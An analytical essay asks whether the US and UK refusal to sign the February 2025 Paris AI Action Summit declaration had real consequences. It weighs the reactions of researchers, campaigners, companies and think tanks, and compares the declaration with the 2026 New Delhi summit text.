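# Did it matter that the United States and Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris AI declaration?

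## What was refused in Paris, and what would count as a consequence

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement) is a non-binding political declaration that creates no legal duties and carries no penalty for breach. Governments issued it on 11 February 2025, at the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The United States and the United Kingdom took part in the summit but declined to sign. Their refusals dominated news coverage of the statement, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

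The Paris meeting was the third in a series. The British government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its subject was frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China both agreed to the summit's declaration (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). The signatories said that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and named testing and evaluation as ways to meet it (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

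A smaller group went further the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the European Union, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on testing AI models. The group included the United States and Britain but not China. In Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024, governments signed a declaration, with 11 signatories by CSIS's count, and AI companies made voluntary safety commitments.

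France, which co-chaired the third summit with India, changed the event's scale and subject. Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025) lists five agenda topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron also wanted investment, and France announced more than €109 billion. CSIS points out that the size of the gathering made consensus much harder to reach. The size also made it likely that any agreed text would be about something other than frontier AI.

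### The text and its signatories

The Paris Statement has six numbered paragraphs. The signatories set out priorities such as wider access to AI, less market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and better international coordination. The concrete steps are few: a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI, founded by nine countries; an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency; and a network of observatories on AI and work. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the United Nations. Only one paragraph, three sentences long, is about safety itself. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". Elsewhere, the word "safe"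 appears only in a list of adjectives. The statement does not mention frontier AI, AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control.

The US government changed while the declaration was being drafted. EU ministers authorised the European Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. The Commission showed drafts to the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January, and Donald Trump took office on 20 January. By 4 February the Commission had what it called the final version. Whatever the United States and Britain objected to in the last few days, the text hardly changed. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a copy dated 7 February, which differs in substance from the published text by one sentence on governance. The published version replaces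 a reference to "mapping" the field with a blander one about taking note of discussions elsewhere.

The best count of the signatories is 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, which MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China but not UK* (2025) gave on 11 February 2025. The copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same total of 60 names. The French presidency's first list, in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has Estonia twice and lacks Cambodia, so it contains 57 different countries, followed by international bodies, research institutes and a company. CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs. The French presidency had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported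 for Reuters. Late additions and different ways of counting organisations probably explain the differences.

### What the two governments did in Paris

The United States set out its position mostly in a speech by Vice President JD Vance at the summit on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he opened by saying that he had not come to discuss AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but AI opportunity. He then made four points: American AI would remain the world standard, and the United States would be the partner of choice for countries adopting it; excessive regulation could kill the industry; AI had to stay free of ideological bias and not be used for censorship; and the administration would pursue growth that favoured workers. He attacked two EU laws by name, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),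 and warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

Vance was harsher in his most quoted line, saying that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). But he also said that America wanted to partner with everyone in the room, and he asked for international rules that would foster the technology. He added that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window", which Hodges (2025) noted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. Vance therefore rejected safety as the organising theme of international AI policy but left room for cooperation on American terms, though he was vague about what those terms would be for frontier AI.

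The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, Britain objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and dealt too little with national security. Downing Street denied any link to the American refusal.

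Britain did join other initiatives in Paris. Its National Cyber Security Centre co-signed *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), an analysis of how attackers might exploit weaknesses in AI systems. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, published it on 7 February, four days before the refusal. The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* also lists Britain as a member of a coalition on AI's environmental footprint. The French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports that the coalition has 91 partners, including ten countries. British participation in these initiatives makes it hard to read the refusal as hostility to sustainability or to working with France. But neither initiative dealt with severe harm from frontier models, so British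 membership is weak evidence about that subject.

### How a non-binding declaration can matter

One reason governments argue over the wording of a declaration that nobody can enforce is that later drafters build on it. The opening lines of the testing statement at Bletchley describe it as "building on the Bletchley Declaration", which was then one day old. Diplomats find it much easier to repeat a sentence that forty governments have already accepted than to win acceptance for a new one.

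A declaration also gives officials a mandate, because a civil servant who wants staff or money for a project can point to a text that her head of government has endorsed. Italy seems to have had this in mind. All the EU member states approved the Paris Statement on 6 February, but Italy attached a reservation saying it would decide later whether to join the public interest AI platform, since too few details were available (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). A government that thought the text had no effect would have had no reason to attach one. Bulgaria took similar care over a Council of Europe recommendation on equality and AI. It abstained in the EU vote because of the wording on gender, and explained that the recommendation, though not legally binding on states, could still produce legal effects for the EU.

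Then there is embarrassment. Once a government has put its name to a pledge, its critics and partners can quote the pledge back, and the government itself likes to be seen keeping it. When the UN launched its dialogue and scientific panel on AI in September 2025, the European Union (2025) described this as "delivering on our promise". (The promise was older than Paris. The signatories there were repeating a commitment from the Global Digital Compact, a UN text of 2024, which is a reason for caution about crediting the Paris Statement with much of what followed.)

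Finally, others learn from a signature what a government will support. The hosts of the next summit learn how ambitious a draft they can circulate, companies learn what their home government expects of them, and smaller states learn whose position is worth joining. They can learn the same things from a refusal, and this is the route by which the two refusals might have mattered most. The other three routes depend on what is in the text. By not signing, the two governments avoided a mandate and possible embarrassment over digital divides, energy and jobs, but the Paris Statement contained almost nothing on frontier AI to build on or break.

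### The symbolic reading and the break reading

The symbolic reading is that the refusal had no effect of its own, because the declaration was not binding and called for little. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that it failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits". If so, signing would not have committed anyone to new steps on frontier AI, and refusing did not release anyone from existing ones. The Trump administration also already had its policy. In his speech, Vance referred to the president's recent executive order on AI and to an action plan, then in preparation, that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". Signing the six-paragraph declaration would not have changed either.

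The break reading is that the refusal ended Western agreement on frontier risk governance, meaning the rules, tests and agreements aimed at severe harm from frontier AI. Its defenders can argue that the text was so weak that signing would have committed the two countries to almost nothing, so declining was a deliberate message that anyone considering a stronger text had to take into account. The value of Bletchley lay largely in who had agreed to it. Now the United States, which had most of the leading AI companies, and Britain, which had founded the summits, were both outside a text that China had signed. Some supporters of the American position thought the change was just as large. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from a think tank that favours light regulation, credited Vance's speech with having "reset the global dialogue on international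 AI policy".

The argument that the refusals marked a break is weakest in the step from this text to frontier AI. The Americans reportedly objected to what it said about multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, and the British wanted more about security. A government could hold either view and still want to test frontier models with its allies. The argument therefore depends mostly on Vance's speech, which was explicit about safety where the refusal was not, and only a little on the missing signatures.

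### Three tests for a consequence

If the break reading is right, cooperation on frontier AI should have lost members, money or content after February 2025, and people should have traced the loss to Paris. If the symbolic reading is right, cooperation should have continued, or changed for reasons unrelated to the Paris Statement. The six places to look are the next summit, the network of government AI testing institutes, companies' safety commitments, British policy, the United Nations, and France's attempt at a new agreement in 2026.

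In each of them, it matters whether the refusal caused a change or only revealed one. Suppose a firm skips its trade association's dinner in March and leaves the association in June. If its directors had already voted in January to leave, its absence from the dinner only revealed that decision. If the other members took offence at the absence and shut the firm out of a joint project, and the firm left because of that, the absence was a cause. In a mixed case, a second firm notices the absence, concludes that the association is finished, and leaves as well. The absence then changed something by spreading news, but only if the second firm would not have heard the news anyway.

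The timing test is whether the change came after 11 February 2025. This is the easiest test to pass, and it can only rule out causation, not prove it. A policy that a government adopted or announced in January cannot be an effect of the refusal, and one that appeared a few days afterwards was probably already being prepared.

The counterfactual test is whether the change would have happened if both governments had signed. The right comparison is with a world in which the same Trump administration signs the Paris Statement but otherwise acts the same, with the same executive order, action plan and vice-presidential speech. Comparing the actual world with one in which Biden's party had kept the presidency would measure the effect of the election. This is the hardest test for the break reading to pass, because the change of administration by itself explains so much of American conduct. The change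 of administration explains less about Britain, where the same Labour government had been in office since July 2024, though British ministers may have been adjusting to the new president, whatever they said.

The citation test is whether anyone involved gave the refusal as a reason for a later decision or event. An on-the-record statement from a minister, company or summit host would be good evidence that the refusal was a cause, particularly if it was awkward for them to make. Silence would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, because diplomats often keep their reasons to themselves. The citation also has to refer to the refusal itself. Vance gave his speech in Paris on the same day, so someone who blames "Paris" for a later failure may well mean the speech.

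## What researchers, campaigners and companies said at the time

Many of the people who complained about the Paris summit in February and March 2025 objected to the declaration's text or to the whole event, not to the two missing signatures. Reporters often covered these complaints in the same articles as the refusal, so it is easy to mistake them all for protests against it. Counting them that way makes the view that the refusal marked a break look more popular than it was.

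### Safety researchers

Some of the harshest criticism was aimed at the draft text, before either government had announced that it would not sign. The week before the summit, the AI policy publication Transformer printed a draft of the Paris Statement, dated 30 January, in an article called *Leaked*. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, said that the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", a remark Transformer repeated after the summit in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft a wasted opportunity to build on the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

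Yoshua Bengio, another prominent computer scientist, complained about the summit itself. He had chaired the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science of AI risk that about 100 experts published shortly before the meeting. He wrote on X that world leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

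Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He blamed the text for the refusal. Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, quotes him as calling the declaration a step backwards and saying that "this weakness led countries not to sign". That fits the reason Britain gave, but not the reported American objections. CSIS notes that Tegmark's institute had itself called on countries not to sign. According to the columnist Parmy Olson, he wanted governments to respond to the security concerns in Bengio's report, and to turn companies' voluntary commitments into a requirement to test new systems before release and share the results.

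Others who worried about frontier risk welcomed the refusals. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that he was "glad the US and UK didn't sign it", because the drafters had ignored risks that France had acknowledged at Bletchley. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the dream of international coordination through the summits seemed to be dead, but he still thought Britain was right not to sign.

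Herbie Bradley had recommended a British refusal in advance. Bradley used to work at the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, and he told Transformer that the leaked draft was all platitudes, with nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He thought signing it would not be in the new American administration's interest, and that in that case Britain should "strongly consider also declining". So people close to AISI were discussing a British refusal openly before the summit began, and at least one of them made it conditional on what Washington did. (Downing Street later denied any such link.)

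These reactions fit poorly with the view that the refusals broke Western agreement on frontier risk. If that agreement had depended on the two signatures, these people should have minded most about losing them, yet several welcomed the refusals. They might have misjudged the consequences. Campaigners who urge governments to reject a weak text usually hope for a stronger one next time, and nothing guaranteed that there would be one.

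### Campaigners and civil society

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected to the refusal. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said that Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI. The BBC, The Guardian and Computer Weekly all quoted this remark. The rest of his statement is about AI-generated misinformation and the freedom of technology companies to decide how to label it. One of the few promises in the safety paragraph of the Paris Statement was to keep working on "information integrity", which gave fact-checkers, but not the safety researchers, a reason to want Britain to sign.

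Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, had faulted the text, but she also criticised the refusal to sign it. She said that Britain's actions "go against the vital global governance that AI needs", according to an early version of The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* (2025). Her colleague Michael Birtwistle told the BBC for *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that he found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. In The Times' *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, he added that he hoped the decision was not a rejection of AI governance. The government had added little to its explanation by July 2025, when Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, answered a question from another member of the House of Lords in almost the same words that Downing Street had used in February.

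Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the American refusal was unsurprising. She suspected that Britain might have no objection to the declaration itself and might simply be trying to stay on the right side of Trump and American investors. In the same article Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, made the case that the refusals were symbolic. He said that he had been to many government events that ended in warm words, and that the ones that mattered had produced institutions and money. He thought that the new foundation for public interest AI and the coalition on sustainability were far more important than the communiqué, and that diplomatic relations would improve as countries worked together through them.

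Other groups criticised the text or the event. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that, on fundamental rights, the signatories had "just committed to talking more". The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, in *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights*, accused the summit of paying lip service to rights while shifting towards deregulation. In New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), Nicolás Grossman of the Global Center on AI Governance said that the summit had missed an opportunity to deal with global inequality. Bengio had used nearly the same words about catastrophic risk, and a summit that satisfied one of them could easily have disappointed the other.

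### Companies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement on the company's website. He mentioned neither the declaration nor the refusal to sign it, though readers could mistake his complaint for a protest against the refusal. He wanted the next summit to give priority to keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced models, and the disruption of the labour market. He expected AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, and he thought governments were moving too slowly to be ready. He also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks, with outside evaluators taking part.

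News reports obscured the target of Amodei's criticism. TRT World reported the two missing signatures, then a defence of the British decision by the prime minister's spokesperson, and then Amodei's "missed opportunity" remark. The Times also placed the remark among the reactions to the refusal. A reader would naturally conclude that he was criticising Washington and London, but his first demand, that democracies should lead, was close to what Vance had said from the stage. Amodei was just as scathing about the event in an interview with the podcast *Hard Fork*, excerpted by the blogger Manton Reece (2025). He predicted that some people at the conference would look like fools within a year or two, and again he was talking about how seriously they took the technology.

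The other large developers mostly talked about the mood. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios that Paris had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul, and TRT World's reporters saw no indication that OpenAI would sign the declaration. On the Monday, a day before the refusal, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk could be missing out. A day earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for economists and philosophers to spend more time on what the world should be like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Because both men spoke before the refusal, neither remark was a reaction to it. Axios reported that the missing signatures did little to dim enthusiasm at the summit's business day. That is some evidence that companies didn't see the refusal as a threat to their plans, but it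 is little help in judging whether they saw it as permission to relax.

Two spokesmen for the British trade body UKAI responded to the refusal in different tones. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that he cautiously welcomed it. He worried about reconciling environmental goals with the industry's demand for energy, and wanted to keep working closely with American partners. Matt Warman, a former digital minister who had become a director of UKAI, agreed that Britain was right to seek American investment, but told The Times that the failure to agree on wording was "likely to be a sign of further disagreements to come". Neither man mentioned severe harm from frontier models.

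### Academics and think tanks

The Oxford academics John Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attached the most weight to the refusal. In *Expert Comment*, they called it "perhaps more significant" than the declaration itself, though they also welcomed the declaration as a shift away from the talk at Bletchley of threats to humanity's survival. They worried that democracies had no common approach to regulating AI in general, including its effects on market power, free speech, jobs and energy. They attributed the British decision to alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

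Mark MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, regretted the refusal in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, for a reason that almost nobody else gave. He thinks that fears of AI escaping human control are far-fetched and distract from nearer dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. He argued that by signing, the United States and Britain could have "cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks". The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to reject the text because it left those risks out, which was the same reason MacCarthy wanted them to accept it. The two sides disagree about nearly everything else, so their shared description of the text is probably right.

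Some commentators saw the refusals as a break in international cooperation on AI. Giulia Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, wrote that they "signal a troubling crisis of multilateralism" and that alignment on AI was cracking under Trump's pressure. According to *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, in the trade publication Silicon UK, the international consensus on safe AI looked "to have been shattered". The law firm Pinsent Masons doubted that much had changed. It allowed that some people would think Britain had damaged its claim to set the standard for trustworthy AI, but pointed out that the Labour government had just introduced a code of practice on AI cybersecurity and had promised statutory guardrails for the most powerful systems. The firm suggested that the refusal was more about rhetoric and signals than about a major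 change of policy.

In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggested that Britain's refusal could be read as a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. They hoped Britain and the EU might form a bloc committed to managing AI risk. This is a generous interpretation. Britain's stated reason supports it, but no one has reported that Britain offered a stronger text of its own.

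Most of those who took the refusal seriously described it more as a symptom than a cause. Torchio said the refusals "signal" a crisis, and Warman called the failed wording a "sign". Much later, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described a British turn away from AI safety that "became prominent" with the refusal. Dudfield was an exception, saying that the refusal would damage Britain's credibility.

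### Was there anything on frontier risk to refuse?

The best argument that the refusal was symbolic is that the declaration contained almost nothing about frontier risk, so two governments could not end an agreement on that subject by declining to sign it. In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe, aiming to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. As Transformer pointed out, the draft had no thresholds and no plan for developing any, and the drafters did not add them later. The 58 countries that signed accepted this omission. If anyone abandoned the Seoul commitment in Paris, those countries did so at least as plainly as the United States and Britain.

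The United States may have helped to weaken the declaration before refusing to sign it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that, according to The Times, the United States had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Torchio lists the same three objections, possibly from the same report. The published text does mention the environment and the United Nations, but not existential risk. Mowshowitz was angry that, in his view, the American delegation had demanded the omission that made the text worthless and then declined to sign anyway. If so, the text's lack of substance is a weaker reason to call the refusal harmless, because the United States was partly responsible for it.

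But the French hosts needed little persuading to play down safety. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction, and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The leaked draft dates from ten days after Trump took office, and its safety paragraph was already as thin as the published one. A draft from before he took office on 20 January would largely settle who removed what. Any American pressure during the drafting would have had its effect whether or not the United States signed.

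The best argument that the refusal marked a break is that the two governments with the leading safety institutes had walked away from the only forum devoted to extreme risks from AI. On this view, the content of the communiqué hardly matters. Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 were already working on the wider social questions, and that Bletchley added a place to discuss the most advanced systems. Britain and the United States had the strongest technical expertise on AI security, so a process without them could not do that job. Wildeford lists Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines as other participants in the Bletchley Declaration that had not signed in Paris, which means at least six of the 28 countries were missing. He doesn't say why those four didn't sign, and they may have had objections of their own.

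Britain and the United States declined to sign one communiqué but did not leave the summit series, and both sent senior politicians to Paris. The summit was also no longer devoted to AI safety. The organisers had moved discussion of Bengio's report to a back room, and other participants had to present the companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Ó hÉigeartaigh mostly blamed the change in agenda and political priorities. He noted that the American and British institutes were still working together, and he thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals. He preferred separate talks on frontier security, partly because he thought the United States would accept a narrow agenda more easily. Campos and Touzet similarly suggested running future summits on two tracks, one of them for frontier AI.

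Judging by the declaration's text, those who called the refusal symbolic have the stronger argument. The refusal could still have been a break if other governments took it as a reason to stop trying to write any joint text on frontier AI, but nobody could have known in February 2025 whether they would.

### What the reactions predicted

The reactions point to four predictions that later events could confirm or refute, though only the first two were at all explicit.

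Dudfield warned that Britain would lose credibility on AI safety. If he was right, other governments should have become less willing to let Britain lead on the subject. Campos and Touzet hoped Britain would instead gain standing as a defender of safety.

A gloomier prediction was that the summits would drop safety or stop altogether. Wildeford expected India, the next host, to repeat France's mistakes by default because its approach to AI seemed close to France's, though he also expected the mood about AI to change again by 2026. Some European officials told CSIS that the lack of tangible results in Paris had led them to consider asking for no more summits and relying on existing efforts, including those at the United Nations. Neither reason was the refusal to sign, so even if the summits had ended, that alone would not have shown that the refusal was a break. Torchio, however, still thought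 the summits were the best hope for coordination.

If the refusal was a real break, cooperation between the safety institutes should also have decayed. MacCarthy did ask whether the American institute would survive, but he was worried about the new administration's review of Biden's policies. An unnamed Labour MP told The Guardian that American companies could stop engaging with AISI if they thought Britain was too restrictive, and that Britain had little room "but to be downstream of the US". Faisal Lalani, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, suggested to New America that Britain had probably refused for fear of losing American engagement with its AI institutes. If they were right, the refusal may have protected cooperation. This would be hard to prove, because cooperation would also have continued if the refusal was only symbolic. A record of somebody in Washington or at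 the companies threatening to disengage would be better evidence.

The refusal might also have made companies feel released from the safety promises they made in Seoul. Wildeford argued that voluntary commitments work only while people care enough to shame those who break them. He complained that the French company Mistral had not produced the safety framework it had promised and that nobody seemed to mind. CSIS observed that the companies that did have frameworks chose not to present them at the official event and used the stage to show off new products. But Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had all published new commitments in the run-up to the summit, and Mowshowitz expected such frameworks to be the summits' main legacy. Those commitments and Mistral's failure to produce a framework both date from before 11 February, so neither can be an effect of the refusal. Only what the companies did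 with their promises afterwards could show whether it had this effect.

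## The next summit: New Delhi, February 2026

The summits continued after Paris, although some European officials had mentioned to CSIS the idea of asking for no more of them. India was already in line to host the next one. On 25 June 2025, Switzerland offered to host the one after that, in Geneva in 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed the plan in New Delhi in February 2026, and Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* adds that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Two more governments probably would not have volunteered to pay for a summit if they had thought the refusals had ruined the series.

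The New Delhi meeting, called the AI Impact Summit, was also far bigger than the one in Paris. It had more than 300,000 registered delegates, over 500 sessions and more than 20 heads of government, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's briefing for clients. But attendance is a poor measure of cooperation between governments. Two attendees wrote in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) that the summit was "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The United States, which had sent its vice president to Paris, sent Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. China sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris, possibly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

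The series continued, so the prediction that it would stop was wrong. The gloomier half of that prediction was that the summits would go on without addressing safety. The original purpose of the series, according to TIME, was to deal with threats from advanced AI. Whether New Delhi still did that depends on what governments signed there.

### Who signed

The New Delhi Declaration is non-binding, like the Paris Statement, and India tried to get as many signatories as it could. On 20 February the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the declaration had more than 70 signatories and that he hoped for over 80. He delayed publication until the next day, explaining, "We are just trying to maximise the number" (eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026)). India published the text on 21 February with the support of 86 countries and two international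 organisations.

Published totals vary because more countries joined later. An undated copy, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries. A longer list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), also undated, adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the total to 90 countries, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

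The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines are on both lists. Of the Bletchley signatories that Wildeford had noticed missing in Paris, only Turkey was still missing, so judged by signatures alone, the damage from Paris lasted one year.

But China, Russia, Iran and Cuba signed as well, and a text that they and the United States can all endorse is unlikely to require much of any of them.

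### What had gone from the text

The declaration has seven themes, which India called chakras, including access to AI resources, science, skills and energy efficiency. Under most of them, the signatories "take note" of a voluntary project, such as a charter on spreading AI more widely or a collection of successful uses. In diplomatic drafting, taking note of something means acknowledging that it exists. The Indian Express' *India AI Impact Summit* reported that countries had said they would participate in these projects, but the wording doesn't commit them to do so.

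Governments said less about severe risk at each summit. The Bletchley Declaration was about frontier AI, the Paris Statement had one short paragraph on safety, and the New Delhi text does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Its nearest reference to either is the remark that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today described the declaration as cautious about dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the text mentions none of them. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, contrasts the omission of frontier AI with the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and with the mood among executives in New Delhi. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested there that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away.

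The New Delhi text also drops every reference to earlier summits, so a diplomat who wants agreed language on frontier risk will find none there to reuse.

International governance also received less support in New Delhi. In Paris, governments had reaffirmed their support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue at the United Nations. The New Delhi signatories qualified their call for "further international cooperation" with the phrase "while respecting national sovereignty", and did not mention the UN or use the word "governance". They also avoided the word "regulation", writing instead of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The change on regulation is smaller than it looks, because none of the concrete steps in the Paris Statement was a rule for companies.

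The Paris declaration had sustainability in its title and included a plan for an observatory on AI's energy use. In New Delhi the word "sustainable" disappeared, and the signatories treated energy use mostly as a matter of engineering and cost rather than an environmental concern. They acknowledged AI's "growing demands" on energy and natural resources and recommended more efficient systems, partly because, they said, affordable AI spreads faster.

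Voluntary action by industry was the exception, and gained ground. The Paris signatories had noted the promises companies made at earlier summits, while those in New Delhi recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" in general. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration. The companies' own commitments in New Delhi were also mild, covering data on how people use AI and testing in more languages.

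The Paris declaration already contained little on frontier risk, so most of what disappeared between Paris and New Delhi was about multilateral institutions, the environment and inclusion.

### A text that Washington could accept

The governments settled the declaration's wording before the summit, so the speeches in New Delhi cannot have shaped it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft dated 10 February, six days before the meeting opened, that matches the final text apart from minor grammatical corrections. The Council circulated the same wording for endorsement on 13 February.

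According to the consultancy DGA Group, the drafters had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, which negotiators renamed the "Trusted AI Commons". The word "inclusivity" is missing from the final text, although it was central to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech at the summit. DGA Group thinks that drafters softened some provisions under "external pressure", but it doesn't say who applied it.

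The United States is the obvious suspect. The Americans had reportedly objected to references to inclusivity in Paris, and both the American and British governments had since taken the word "safety" out of the names of their own AI institutes. India's position also seems to have moved. In Paris, where he was co-host, Modi had called for "governance and standards" to manage the risks of AI, as The Wire reported. Neither word is in the declaration that his government produced a year later. (A leader's speech and a text negotiated with about 90 governments are different things, and an early Indian draft may have contained both.)

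The EU, by contrast, withheld support from some of the projects because they duplicated work at the UN, according to DGA Group. The Indian Express likewise reported that the EU had reservations about passages that closely resembled UN charters, and that it signed anyway because India was an important trading ally.

The New Delhi summit is the best argument so far that the refusal had an effect. India wanted many signatories and had seen the United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris declaration, so it had good reason to write a text that both would sign.

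If the Trump administration had signed in Paris but otherwise acted as it did, India would still have heard Vance's speech, and American negotiators would still have objected to the same words in the New Delhi drafts. The refusal did prove that the United States would rather stay out of a summit text, and put up with the headlines, than accept language it disliked. That probably strengthened the American negotiators' bargaining position a little, but it is hard to believe that it did much more, because India could have learned nearly all of this by asking them.

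### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

On 20 February, the day before India published the declaration with the United States' name on it, Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he complained that many international forums kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", citing the UN's dialogue on AI as an example. He described climate and equity as "risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy. He also doubted that the change in the summits' names, from safety to action to impact, was much more than "cosmetic".

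This is consistent with signing the declaration, since the signatories did not agree to any global governance. The Brookings commentary suggests that the United States may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration's text fits that position closely.

An acceptable text made it possible for the United States to sign, but doesn't explain why it chose to. In the same speech, Kratsios told governments that putting AI to work for their people did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic", yet a declaration in which governments mostly take note of voluntary projects is almost purely symbolic.

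Relations with India help to explain that. On the same Friday the two countries signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. ISAS, a research institute at the National University of Singapore, described these agreements as "targeted strategic bargains" that tied AI governance to semiconductors, critical minerals and investment in data centres. Kratsios spent much of his speech offering American chips and models to countries that wanted "sovereign" AI, and he announced new sources of finance for buying them. Spoiling the host's declaration in the same week would have been bad salesmanship. Vance had less to lose by annoying his hosts in Paris, where he used his speech to attack European law.

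The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because no American official has said that the United States signed to please India. But the EU reportedly signed a text it had doubts about for much the same reason, so it is plausible that the United States did too.

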